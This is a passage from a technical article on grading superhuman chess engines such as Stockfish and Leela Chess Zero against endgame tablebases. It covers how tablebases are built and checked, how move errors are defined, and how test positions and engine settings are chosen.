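# Measuring the errors of superhuman chess engines against endgame tablebases

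## Chess engines, exact values and what counts as an error

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move, usually with a number that rates the position. Engines overtook the best human players in the mid-2000s and have extended their lead since. Two of the strongest, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, are free and open-source. An engine that no grandmaster can beat may still make a move that turns a won position into a draw or a loss. It is hard to find out how often this happens, because no human plays well enough to notice.

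Endgame tablebases avoid this difficulty for a small part of chess. They are computed tables that hold the true result of every position with up to seven pieces on the board. Researchers can give an engine one of these positions, deny it access to the tables, and then look up whether its move was right.

### Why every position has a true result

Chess has no chance or hidden information, and its rules force every game to end. Under *Article 9* of the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, a game is drawn automatically once the same position has appeared five times, or once each player has made 75 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. The 75-move limit alone makes chess finite. A game can have at most 30 captures, since the kings stay on the board, and 96 pawn moves, since each of the sixteen pawns can move at most six times, so every game must end before move 10,000.

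If a game must end, one can reason about it from the end. Checkmate is a loss for the side to move. Stalemate, where the side to move has no legal move but is not in check, is a draw. Now step back one move. If the side to move can leave the opponent in a lost position, its own position is a win. If every legal move leaves the opponent in a won position, it is a loss. In all other cases it is a draw. Keep stepping back and every position gets exactly one label. That label is the position's exact value: win, draw or loss for the side to move when both sides play perfectly. Write v(P) for the value of position P, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and write P·m for the position after move m. Then, wherever the game is not yet over,

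v(P) = the maximum, over all legal moves m, of −v(P·m).

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and the opponent's win is the mover's loss.

Shannon (1950) described this procedure in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, one of the first papers on the subject. The underlying result is that each position is a win for one side, a win for the other or a draw. Textbooks tend to credit it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and his 1913 article on chess, which slightly overstates his contribution. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, went back to the German original and found that Zermelo did not reason backward from the end, allowed games to go on forever, and cared mostly about how long a win can take. László Kalmár stated the result clearly about fifteen years later. He also proved that a player who can force a win can do so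 without repeating any position, so the repetition rules never turn a won position into a draw. Amir and Evstigneev (2017), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, extended the three-way result to every two-player game of complete information with alternating moves and a finite number of stages.

None of this gives the value of a particular position. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves at each turn and games of 40 moves, or about 10^120 possible lines of play. A machine that checked a million lines per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A dictionary of all positions is also impractical, since he estimated that there are roughly 10^43 of them. Even the value of the starting position is still unknown. Shannon took master games as evidence that it is a draw, but he could prove that White has at least a draw only for a modified game in which players may pass.

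When few pieces remain, there are few enough positions for a computer to label every one by working backward from the checkmates, a method called retrograde analysis. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, by Haque, Husna and colleagues, reports that complete tables exist for seven or fewer pieces and that eight-piece tables are under construction.

### Counting pieces and naming endings

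Chess players often use "piece" to mean any chessman except a pawn. In work on tablebases, the word covers every chessman, including kings and pawns, so a "four-piece ending" has the two kings and two other chessmen.

Each ending has a short code that lists its material. Capital letters stand for White's pieces and small letters for Black's: K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop, N for knight and P for pawn. KQkr is king and queen against king and rook, and KRk, a three-piece ending, is king and rook against king. The code doesn't specify where the pieces stand or whose turn it is, so one code covers many positions. KQRkq, a five-piece ending that Haque and colleagues tested, has over 200 million.

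### How the two engines choose a move

Outside the tablebases, an engine has no access to v(P) and has to use an approximation. Shannon suggested an approximate evaluation that can be applied to any position. His example counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. A score like this is useless in the middle of an exchange of queens, when one side is a queen ahead for only one move. The engine therefore also needs to search. It looks some moves ahead, evaluates the position at the end of each line, and assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the engine. This is called minimax. In Shannon's worked example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies to them leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

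Stockfish is a distant descendant of that design. It searches one half-move deep, then two, then three, and so on, and it saves work with a method called alpha-beta. In Shannon's example, once the program has scored the first move at +1, it can discard the second move after finding one Black reply that holds its score below +1, without searching the other replies. The shortcut is safe because a full search would have chosen a move with the same score.

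Most of Stockfish's pruning rests on weaker grounds. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, the program drops branches that look unpromising, searches others to a reduced depth, and searches important ones, such as checks, beyond the nominal depth. At high depths, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per half-move on average. At depth 50, that gives about 600 million positions, compared with about 10^74 in a full tree with 30 moves at every turn. As a result, Stockfish sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found at a lower depth.

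A small neural network evaluates the position at the end of each line. The network is an NNUE, which the announcement of Stockfish 14 expands as "efficiently updatable neural network". One move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can reuse most of the previous calculation and evaluate a position in less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor. The announcement of Stockfish 18 gives a speed of over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware.

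Leela Chess Zero looks at far fewer positions and does much more computation on each. It is an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and volunteers donate computing power to train it. Its large neural network, which normally runs on a graphics card, takes in a position and produces two main outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a prior probability, in effect a guess at how likely the move is to be best. The value head estimates the result of the game.

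The network can choose a move without any search. A move chosen this way is a raw network move. Leela Chess Zero's release notes, *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.0*, list one mode that plays the policy head's top choice and another that plays the move with the best value-head evaluation. Experimenters like such settings because they separate what the network has learned from what search adds.

In normal play Leela runs a Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS (despite the name, this version involves no random playing-out of games). The search builds a tree of positions one at a time:

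1. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree it has built so far. At each step it favours moves that have done well in the search, and moves with a high prior probability that it has visited little.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and runs the network on it.
3. It carries the value head's estimate back up the path and updates the running average of every move along the way.

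Each such pass is called a simulation. When the simulation budget runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits. These budgets are tiny by Stockfish's standards. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran Leela at 400 simulations per position by default and treated its play at that setting as superhuman.

### An evaluation is an estimate

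Both engines report an estimate for the position rather than its exact value. Since the NNUE network arrived, Stockfish's developers have scaled its evaluation so that 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning. They fitted the scale to games that Stockfish played against itself with a minute on the clock plus 0.6 seconds per move, and they expect the fitted curves to shift as the engine improves. The evaluation is therefore a forecast about games between two particular, fallible players. The exact value of a position that Stockfish rates at 1.0 is a win or a draw (or a loss, if the estimate is badly off), and it does not depend on who is playing or how long they think.

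Leela's output was also ambiguous. As Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains, AlphaZero and the early Leela networks counted a draw as half a win and produced a single expected score, so an even score could mean either a dead draw or a sharp position that either side might win. Networks since July 2019 remove this ambiguity by predicting win, draw and loss separately. The three probabilities are still estimates, however, whereas under perfect play one outcome is certain.

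An engine can also evaluate a position wrongly without playing a bad move. It may rate a won position as roughly level and still play a winning move, because it only has to rank that move above the others.

### What counts as a move error

Haque and colleagues call a move a mistake when it changes the game-theoretic outcome. In the notation above, a move m in position P is a move error when −v(P·m) is less than v(P), meaning that m turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. No move can raise the value, since v(P) is already the value of the best move. They exclude lost positions because no move can lower the value there.

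Under this definition, a move that wins more slowly than another is not an error. Suppose a KRk position has the white king on b6, the white rook on h7, the black king on a8 (the top left corner, from White's side) and White to move. White can checkmate immediately by moving the rook to h8. If the rook goes to g7 instead, Black's only legal move is king to b8, and White mates with rook to g8. This takes one move longer, but the exact value after rook to g7 is still a win for White, so the move is not an error. Rook to b7 is an error because it turns the win into a draw by stalemate, since the black king is not in check and has no legal move. White's other nineteen legal moves all keep the win.

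Shannon made the same point about perfect players, for whom "a smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one." A stricter standard would require the fastest win. Haque and colleagues mention that option but do not use it. This seems right if the aim is to find moves that worsen the result, since no opponent can punish rook to g7.

The coarse definition can miss a failure to win. A side that kept choosing slower wins could move its rook back and forth until the opponent claimed a draw, which FIDE allows after 50 moves by each player without a capture or a pawn move. A grader who looked only at the placement of the pieces might find no error anywhere in the game. The definition also doesn't account for difficulty. A move that turns a draw most opponents would lose into one that anybody could hold is not an error, though a human coach would certainly criticize it.

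### Why superhuman play is hard to grade

An engine's strength is usually judged by its match results. The Elo rating system converts match scores into rating differences, and uses those differences to predict scores. It has more or less stopped working for comparing engines with people. Stockfish's developers say that a human would have to play the engine long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins, which is almost impossible now that the gap is so large. Elo ratings still work between engines, but draws compress the differences. The developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a result they call convincing but which corresponds to a difference of only about 60 Elo points.

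Game results can prove that an engine makes errors. Haque and colleagues point out that when these programs play themselves, sometimes White wins and sometimes Black, which could not happen if both sides played perfectly from the same starting position. Engine testers commonly play each opening twice with the colours swapped, and a perfect player would score at least half the points over such a pair, whatever the opening. Stockfish 19, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) lists under 5 September 2026, wins more than three times as many of these pairs as it loses against version 18, but each version loses some, so both make errors.

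We cannot tell from the score of a match where the engines made errors. Stockfish won 41 games, drew 36 and lost 23 in the 2026 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the superfinal*. Those 23 losses are not 23 known errors, because organisers of engine matches often pick openings that favour one side, to reduce the number of draws, and a game may be lost before the engines make a move of their own. A drawn game can also contain errors, if one side makes a losing move and the other then throws away the win.

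People can see who won a chess game, but grading a single move requires knowing the right answer, and Fluri and colleagues start from the observation that humans do not know it. When a grandmaster and an engine disagree about a move in the middle of a game, the grandmaster is probably wrong, and when the engine is wrong, nobody can tell from the disagreement alone. Supervising a system when the correct answer is hard or impossible to obtain is a general problem that machine-learning researchers call scalable oversight.

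A second engine can be used to check the first, but its evaluations are also estimates, and Stockfish and Leela are less independent than they look. The Stockfish project trains its network on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network has rescored, so a mistaken evaluation in one could well appear in the other. Fluri and colleagues instead check whether an engine's evaluations contradict each other, which can show that at least one is wrong but not always which. A tablebase is calculated from the rules of chess, without evaluations, so it can identify which move was the error.

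## How endgame tablebases are built and what they guarantee

Tablebase builders apply the formula for exact values backwards, to one small set of pieces at a time. They list every position in an ending such as KQk (king and queen against king), then start from the checkmates, whose values need no calculation.

### Working backwards from checkmate

A ply is a single move by one player. Retrograde analysis alternates between White's plies and Black's. The version below finds White's wins and follows *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* (Hurd, 2005), whose definitions are precise enough for a computer to check proofs about them.

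1. List every legal arrangement of the pieces, both with White to move and with Black to move.
2. Collect the positions in which Black is in checkmate. Call this set B(0).
3. Collect the positions with White to move in which at least one legal move leads into B(0). Call this set W(0). Here White can mate at once.
4. Form B(1) by adding to B(0) every position with Black to move in which Black has a legal move and all of Black's legal moves lead into W(0).
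5. Form W(1) from B(1) by the rule in step 3, then B(2) from W(1) by the rule in step 4, and continue until there is nothing left to add.

The builders then swap the colours to find Black's wins, and label everything still unmarked a draw.

Step 4 requires Black to have a legal move. Without this condition, every stalemate would count as a win for White, because a stalemated player has no move that escapes.

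The unmarked positions are draws because the defender can stay among them. If Black is to move in a position outside all the B sets, either Black is stalemated or at least one move leads to a position outside all the W sets. White then has no move into a B set, because a position with such a move would be in a W set. Black can therefore avoid mate indefinitely, and the same argument applies to White with the colours swapped.

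Suppose the white king is on c5, the white queen on h7 and the black king on c8, with White to move. White can't mate immediately, but king to c6 forces mate. The white king then guards b7, c7 and d7, so Black can only go to b8 or d8. After king to b8, queen to b7 is mate, and after king to d8, queen to d7 is mate. A program finds this line in reverse. The two checkmate positions belong to B(0). The positions just before them enter W(0), one ply from mate. The position with the kings on c6 and c8 enters B(1), two plies from mate, because both of Black's moves lead into W(0). The starting position enters W(1), three plies from mate, because king to c6 leads into B(1).

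KQk has no pawns, so rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's result, and a program can always bring the black king onto one of the ten squares in the triangle with corners a1, d1 and d4. The white king then has at most 60 squares and the queen at most 62, which gives an upper bound of 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 positions for each side to move. The white king has 60 squares only when the black king is in the corner, and otherwise has 58 or 55. When the black king is on the long diagonal, reflecting the board across that diagonal also produces duplicates. Allowing for both leaves 462 arrangements of the kings, and 462 × 62 = 28,644 positions for each side to move. Some of these are still illegal with White to move, because Black is in check. White wins nearly all the legal ones in ten moves or fewer. The draws are stalemates and positions in which White cannot avoid losing the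 queen.

Each additional piece multiplies the number of positions by about sixty, roughly the number of free squares. Pawns increase the number somewhat further because they move in only one direction, which leaves left-right reflection as the only symmetry.

### Captures and promotions

Captures and promotions lead to other endings, whose tables must be built first. In KQkr, taking the rook produces a KQk position, so the program needs the KQk table to evaluate the capture. Even KQk depends on the trivial ending with two bare kings, since Black can sometimes take the queen. A promotion changes the material but not the number of pieces, so building KPk requires the tables for KQk, KRk, KBk and KNk.

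Captures and promotions lead to other endings, whose tables must be built first. *Op1*, by the free chess server Lichess, presents a partial eight-piece tablebase. Its construction order starts with pawnless endings and adds one pawn at a time, up to six, using the complete seven-piece tables to settle captures. A single ending can depend on many others. In KRPPPkrp, each pawn may stay a pawn or become any of four pieces, which gives 35 combinations for White's three pawns and 5 for Black's one. That makes 175 eight-piece endings, counting KRPPPkrp itself, compared with 8 if pawns could promote only to queens.

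Participants in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (jkominek, syzygy, Geezer one and others, 2026) argued about whether that shortcut would be good enough. One guessed that tables built this way would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The chess programmer H. G. Muller argued that mistakes in absurd positions, such as those with three pawns waiting on the seventh rank, seldom spread to sensible ones. Ronald de Man, who posts as syzygy and wrote the generator for the Syzygy tablebases, replied that "usually" is not enough for a correct table. A small rate of wrong entries may well be acceptable to somebody who wants a stronger engine, but de Man's standard seems right for grading engines that seldom err, because a wrong entry can make a good move look like an error.

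Hurd and Haworth's *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* describes a bug that spread from smaller tables to larger ones. FEG, a generator by Johan de Koning, missed the checkmates in endings where the longest win is a mate in one. The bug affected seven four-piece tables, including KNNk, then 35 five-piece tables and many six-piece ones before Marc Bourzutschky noticed it while building the six-piece set.

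The dependence on other tables also complicates step 5. In endings such as KQkr and KRkr, a round can add no wins even though later rounds will, because a capture may lead to a win that takes many more moves. One efficient algorithm therefore has to run a minimum number of rounds, even if some of them add no wins.

### Checking a finished table

After generating a table, builders check it in a second pass that compares every entry with the entries one move away. If White can mate in three plies, some move must lead to a position where Black is mated in two, and no move may lead to a quicker mate.

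This check needs the distances because a table with only the labels win, draw and loss could satisfy the formula for v(P) at every position and still be wrong. A group of supposed wins could form a circle, each justified by a move to the next, without any of them reaching mate. With distances, a win in three plies has to depend on a mate in two, and that on a mate in one, so every chain must end at checkmate.

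A table that passes is therefore correct, provided that the neighbouring tables are correct and the checking program implements the rules of chess correctly. The second condition is harder to establish. Eugene Nalimov's tables were standard in the 2000s, and his checking program shared 80% of its code with his generator, so the check could miss a misunderstanding of the rules in the shared code. Hurd and Haworth still call the check valuable because it caught some faulty tables, and they report that nobody had found an error in the tables he released.

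Comparison with somebody else's tables is better evidence. Nalimov's tables and a separate set by Christoph Wirth contain the same number of mutual zugzwangs (positions where each side would do better if the other had to move) in every ending with up to five pieces. In *Ken Thompson's 6-man Tables*, Tamplin and Haworth compared results from 64 of Thompson's pawnless six-piece tables with the findings of four other builders and found them identical or compatible. But when the checkers researcher Jonathan Schaeffer compared his endgame tables with an independent set, he found errors in both.

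Hurd had a computer prove that tablebase entries follow from the laws of chess. He translated the laws, leaving out pawns and castling, into about 60 definitions in formal logic. A theorem prover, a program that accepts only valid steps of inference, then proved which positions are checkmate and derived each later set of positions from the one before. People need to check only that the definitions match FIDE's text and that the prover's small core and some code for handling large sets are correct. The results agreed with Nalimov's, but the method could handle only pawnless endings with up to four pieces, because the sets of positions became too hard to compress.

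With seven pieces, one has to rely on agreement between separate computations. The longest win in the Syzygy tables takes 517 moves (1,034 plies) to reach a winning capture, the same length that Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval had found in 2006, twelve years before the Syzygy set was complete. This one match is encouraging, but it does not check the other 400 trillion entries. Small endings allow a simpler safeguard. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes retrograde tables for two chess endings, written from scratch so that they shared no code or data with the network under test.

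### Three measures of distance

The tables described so far count moves to checkmate, but builders use three measures:

- Distance to mate (DTM) is the number of moves to checkmate.
- Distance to conversion (DTC) is the number of moves to checkmate, a winning capture or a winning promotion, whichever comes first.
- Distance to zeroing (DTZ) is the number of moves to checkmate, a winning capture or any winning pawn move. Captures and pawn moves set the counter for the fifty-move rule back to zero, which explains the name.

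All three metrics assume that the winner tries to shorten the distance and the loser tries to lengthen it. In a won position, DTZ ≤ DTC ≤ DTM.

The best move can depend on the measure. Suppose White has a king on b6 and a queen on c2, Black has a king on b8 and a rook on d1, and it is White's move. The quickest mate is queen to c7, king to a8, queen to a7, which takes two moves. Taking the rook completes a conversion in one move, so the capture is best by DTC. Mate then takes three moves in all, since Black replies king to c8 and White needs a waiting move before mating on the back rank. Without pawns, DTZ equals DTC, so the capture is also best by DTZ. With pawns, the two can differ. If White has a king on b7 and a pawn on a5, and Black's king is far away on h1, DTZ is 1 because White can push the pawn, while DTC is 3 because the pawn needs three moves to promote.

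All these moves win, so none is a move error. But an engine that confuses one measure with another can fail to win. Hurd and Haworth give a KQkr position with White's king on a1 and queen on d7, and Black's king on a5 and rook on g4. White can take the rook. An engine that treats a DTZ table as a DTM table compares the short distance to the capture with the longer distance from the capture to mate, so it rates the capture as slower and avoids it. It repeatedly gives check without making progress, though the table lists every one of its moves as winning.

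### The fifty-move rule and the history of the game

Tables that ignore the fifty-move rule list some positions as wins even though a competent opponent would use the rule to claim a draw. Chess players call such a position a cursed win for one side and a blessed loss for the other. Syzygy tables account for the rule and so distinguish five results: win, cursed win, draw, blessed loss and loss.

With three or four pieces, the distinction makes no difference to a position that starts with the counter at zero, because every forced win ends in mate in fewer than 50 moves. It begins to matter with five pieces, mainly in KBBkn and KNNkp. Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling argued in 1851 that the knight could hold a draw in KBBkn. Tablebases showed that the bishops generally win, but that they can need 66 moves to reach a conversion. FIDE allowed 75 moves in this ending and several others in 1988,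 then returned to 50 for all of them in 1992. The longest winning stretch without a capture or pawn move exceeds 80 moves with five pieces, 240 with six and 510 with seven. Under current rules, the game is drawn automatically after 75 such moves by each side, so the longest of these wins are impossible even if the defender never claims a draw.

Some positions therefore have two defensible exact values, one with the fifty-move rule and one without, and researchers should state which they used when they report an error rate. With the rule, the value also depends on the counter. If White needs three more moves to mate but the defender can claim a draw after two, White can't force a win. Tablebase values that account for the rule normally assume the counter is at zero, but it may be higher when an engine reaches the position in a game.

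Repetition causes a similar difficulty, since a player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, and tables contain no record of earlier moves. Kalmár proved that a player with a winning position can win without repeating any position from then on, but the winning line might pass through positions that have already occurred twice in the game. This problem does not arise when play starts from a freshly set-up position, because there are no earlier moves.

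The tables also assume that neither side may castle. Haworth noted this about the six-piece tables in *6-man Chess Solved* (2005) and mentioned a few composed studies where it matters. Real games hardly ever reach a small ending with castling rights intact, and Lichess puts the share of eight-piece positions with such rights at less than 0.2%. Builders do include en passant, the capture of a pawn that has just advanced two squares, because it comes up often in pawn endings.

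### From three pieces to eight

In *On the Application of Dynamic Programming to the Determination of Optimal Play* (1964), Bellman proposed using dynamic programming to work out king-and-pawn endings on the computers then available. He thought the same approach would probably solve the whole game of checkers. His journal article followed in 1965. The first computer-built tables usually cited are in Thomas Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis, which covered KQk, KRk, KPk, KQkr, KRkb and KRkn. In 1977 the grandmaster Walter Browne played against Thompson's KQkr table, and Thompson and others later built tables for the four- and five-piece endings.

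Nalimov completed his six-piece tables in August 2005. The set left out endings with five pieces against a bare king, on the assumption that nobody needed them. In 2012 Vladimir Makhnychev and Victor Zakharov used the Lomonosov supercomputer in Moscow to extend DTM tables to seven pieces, again omitting endings against a bare king. Sources put the size of the seven-piece tables at 100 to 140 terabytes. They have been offline since a ransomware attack in 2021.

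The seven-piece tables in general use are the Syzygy set, which Bojun Guo generated in 2018 with de Man's program. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the set includes the endings against a bare king that Lomonosov skipped. It stores 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. Each ending has one file with the results, which an engine can consult during its search, and another with the DTZ values, which it uses to finish the game.

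Stockfish gains little from access to tablebases. *Tablebase suggestion*, by Ajedrecista and Jouni, gives the score of a match of 50,000 fast games between Stockfish with six-piece tables and Stockfish without them. The version with tables won 13,853 games and lost 13,671, a difference within the margin of error. This puts an upper limit on how often endgame errors decide whole games, but it is much weaker evidence of how often Stockfish errs in difficult endings, because few games reach one with the result still in doubt.

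| Pieces | Unique legal positions | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 25.8 KB (Syzygy) |
| 4 | 125,246,598 | 4.3 MB (Syzygy) |
| 5 | 25,912,594,054 | 979.6 MB (Syzygy) |
| 6 | 3,787,154,440,416 | 160.2 GB (Syzygy) |
| 7 | 423,836,835,667,331 | 18.4 TB (Syzygy) |
| 8, partial (op1) | about 5.0 × 10^14 | 63 TiB, about 69 TB (DTC) |
| 8, complete | about 3.8 × 10^16 | 1–2 PB (de Man's estimate) |

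A complete eight-piece set would have about 90 times as many positions as the seven-piece set. Bourzutschky found a part of it that he could compute without the rest. His tables, called op1, cover positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote unless something is captured first. Moves that capture nothing, including promotions by other pawns, leave the two pawns facing each other and so lead to another op1 position. Captures lead to seven-piece positions, whose results are already known. The restriction also saves space, since there are 120 ways to place such a pair, compared with 2,256 ways to place a white and a black pawn freely.

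The op1 tables came online in late 2025, and Lichess announced them in February 2026. They omit endings in which one side has only a king and a pawn. They contain 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions, but Lichess found that they cover about half of the eight-piece endings in databases of both human and engine games. This is probably because a game starts with eight facing pairs of pawns and often still has one such pair when eight pieces remain. This coverage makes the tables a natural place to test whether results from smaller endings carry over.

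Analysts took about thirty years to conclude that bishop to h1 was Black's only drawing move at move 66 in the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, and the op1 tablebase confirms this. The longest known win in op1 takes 584 moves to reach a conversion. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) points out that this win is of theoretical interest only, because it requires ignoring the fifty-move rule.

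Complete eight-piece tables still do not exist, and opinions differ on how close they are. Lichess says they are "not on the horizon", while de Man expects someone to compute them eventually. In February 2026, he estimated that the largest pawnless tables would need 37.2 terabytes of memory with a simple method that uses one byte per position (Nordlandia and syzygy (2026), in *Tablebase suggestion*). A more economical algorithm would need about 2.3 terabytes, which is within the range of a large server. Bourzutschky has already published statistics for many pawnless eight-piece endings, though de Man did not know whether the tables had survived. Endings with pawns would be slower to compute, because each promotion requires a lookup in another enormous table. Bourzutschky has also extended the op1 idea to some nine-piece positions with two facing pairs of pawns, where every capture leads back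 to op1.

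## Turning a tablebase into a test of an engine

To grade an engine with a tablebase, a researcher gives the engine a position, asks for one move, and looks up whether that move worsened the position's exact value. Haque (2021) did this with Leela Chess Zero on millions of positions in a University of Alberta master's thesis, *On the Road to Perfection*. The error rate depends on which positions the researcher includes and how the engine is set up, and some of these choices change it a lot.

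### The procedure

For a single ending, such as KQkq, Haque's procedure amounts to six steps:

1. Generate every placement of the pieces, with each side to move, and keep one position from each group of symmetric copies.
2. Discard illegal positions. In a legal position each side has exactly one king, no pawn stands on the first or last rank, and the side to move cannot capture the enemy king.
3. For every legal move m in a position P, look up v(P·m), and sort the moves into winning, drawing and losing ones.
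4. Keep P only if it is non-trivial, meaning that its moves fall into at least two of these groups.
5. Give P to the engine with a fixed search budget and record the move it chooses, e(P).
6. Count an error if −v(P·e(P)) is less than v(P).

If S is the set of positions left after step 4, then

error rate on S = (number of positions P in S with −v(P·e(P)) < v(P)) ÷ (number of positions in S).

Running the engine takes far longer than querying the tablebase. For KQkq, generating the positions took 3 hours on one processor core and looking them up took about 36 hours, but Leela took 30 days to play its moves at four search settings. Haque estimated that the lookups for the five-piece ending KQRkq would take 82 days, and so tested a random 1% of its positions.

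Step 1 follows the definitions in Kryukov's *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames*, which add a swap of colours to the usual reflections of the board. A pawnless position can therefore have up to 16 equivalent versions. A position with pawns can have up to 4, because pawns allow only left-right reflection.

In the forum thread *Counting endgame positions*, one contributor calculates that KQk with Black to move has 223,944 legal placements, which reduce by symmetry to 28,056. Reducing by the placement of the kings alone gives 28,644. The 588 extra positions are duplicates with both kings on the same long diagonal, so reflecting the board across it moves only the queen.

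Keeping only one of the mirrored copies of a position could change the error rate, because each copy is a different input to a neural network, which may choose a different move. Haque left this question for later work.

Some duplicate positions also seem to have remained in Haque's data. In KPkp, the white pawn can stand on 48 squares and the black pawn on the remaining 47, the kings can be placed in 3,612 ways, and either side can be to move. Dividing by the four symmetries gives at most 4,074,336 distinct positions, and Kryukov's count adds 23,017 with en passant rights. Haque reports 4,733,080 non-trivial positions, which is more than that total, so positions that differ only by a swap of colours were probably counted separately. This inflates the number of errors but should barely affect the error rate.

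### Which positions to include

Step 4 removes lost positions automatically, because every move from a lost position leaves the opponent with a win. It also removes positions in which every move draws or every move wins. In KNk, for example, every position is a draw, so a program that moved at random would make no errors.

The filter changes the error rate by changing the denominator. Haque's KQRkq sample had 2,049,112 positions, of which 1,214,165 were legal and 830,716 were non-trivial (683,022 wins and 147,694 draws). At 1,600 simulations, Leela erred in 0.0278% of the non-trivial positions, or about 231 of them. If we divide the same 231 errors by all the legal positions, the rate falls to 0.019%. In general, if a fraction q of the positions in a set are non-trivial, the error rate on the whole set is q times the rate on the non-trivial positions, so adding enough trivial positions can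 bring any engine's error rate close to zero.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) excluded lost positions but kept trivial ones. Its three-piece results include 52,234 positions in KBk and 53,806 in KNk, all of them draws in which neither engine could make a mistake. Its error rates therefore can't be compared directly with Haque's, even for the same ending.

Sadmine and colleagues list only 569,812 positions for KPkp, about an eighth of Haque's number, even though they kept trivial positions, which should make their set larger. They list vertical and diagonal mirroring as symmetries and do not restrict them to pawnless endings. If they also applied them to endings with pawns, they tested an arbitrary fraction of KPkp. The individual grades would still be right, provided they looked up the same positions in the tablebase that they gave to the engines, but the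 error rate would describe only that fraction.

According to the thesis, the test set had three three-piece endings (KPk, KQk and KRk) and six four-piece endings in which each side has two pieces and a reasonable share of wins. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022), a conference paper based on the same experiments, describes the set more broadly, as all non-trivial three- and four-piece endings. Haque left out KRkb because Black never wins it, although White wins 81.6% of positions and draws the rest, which leaves plenty of opportunity for error. Averages over "four-piece endings" in this work cover only the six he chose.

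### Random positions and positions from games

Haque gave every distinct position equal weight. This makes the test easy to repeat, but it also means the test includes positions that players would seldom reach. Some may even be impossible to reach from the start of a game, since Kryukov considers that a full legality check would take too much computation.

Random placement also tends to leave pieces open to capture. Among the winning positions that Sadmine and colleagues tested, Black's only pawn was under attack in about 29% of those in KRkp and 58% of those in KQRkp. Such positions may be much easier than the ones in which strong players have to make a decision. Random positions can also differ greatly from those in real games. For example, the op1 tables contain 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece positions in game databases.

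A researcher can instead take positions from recorded games, as *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) did for human players. Each position then counts as many times as it occurs, so the error rate estimates how often players go wrong in practice. That rate also depends on whose games the researcher uses, because players who avoid difficult endings contribute few of them. Game positions seem better for estimating how much endgame errors matter in play, and random positions for finding errors that games would rarely expose.

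### Setting up the engine

An engine with access to the tables could look up the answers, so the tester must switch this access off. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* lists an option, with no default, for the location of Syzygy files. If the user supplies files with DTZ values, another option, on by default, makes the engine choose only among winning moves with the shortest DTZ. Its error rate in won positions would then be zero, regardless of what the network had learned.

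Haque changed two other settings:

- **Threads.** Leela normally uses several processor threads that work on the same search tree, and the order in which they finish varies. The same position can therefore produce different moves on different runs. Haque used one thread, which is slower but makes every error reproducible.
- **Smart pruning.** Leela normally stops exploring moves early if they look unpromising. Haque noticed that, as a result, the search sometimes skipped the move that AlphaZero's selection formula would have picked, and disabled the feature to stay close to AlphaZero.

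Haque limited the search by number of simulations, because with a time limit the moves would depend on the speed of the hardware. He tested the raw network and budgets of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. Leela uses 800 in the games it plays against itself for training. The budgets are small because Haque had limited computing power, and Leela might avoid many of the errors with tournament hardware and time. Giving two different engines the same number of positions to search is also a poor way to equalize them, since Leela does much more computation on each position than Stockfish.

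A newly set-up position has no history, which avoids the problem of repetition but creates a small problem for Leela, whose network takes seven earlier positions as input along with the current one. A setting in Leela controls how the missing positions are filled in. Sadmine and colleagues set the fifty-move counter to zero and disabled castling and en passant.

### Decision depth

An error rate counts all non-trivial positions equally, so Haque also sorted them by decision depth. For a won position, decision depth is the distance to mate in plies. For a drawn position with at least one losing move, it is the longest distance to mate after such a move.

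Haque's example has the white king on h6 and queen on a7, and the black king on a1 and queen on b5. Black is to move and in check. Moving the king to b1 or b2 draws. Black can also block the check with the queen on a4, a5 or a6, but White then takes the queen and wins. The distances to mate after the three blocking moves are 15, 15 and 17 plies, so the decision depth is the largest of these, 17.

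Haque and colleagues call decision depth a rough measure of difficulty, and the example shows why. A search that ran to checkmate would need 17 plies after the worst blocking move to prove that the move loses, but any engine can detect much sooner that Black has lost the queen for nothing. In a won position, decision depth measures how far away the mate is, but not how many moves keep the win. If nineteen moves out of twenty win, the position may be easy even when mate is fifty moves away.

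### Other ways to grade a move

A stricter test would also penalize winning moves that delay mate. If a won position is d plies from mate, the best move leaves d − 1, and a slower winning move leaves more. In the KRk example with the black king on a8, rook to g7 loses two plies because it leaves mate two plies away, whereas rook to h8 mates at once.

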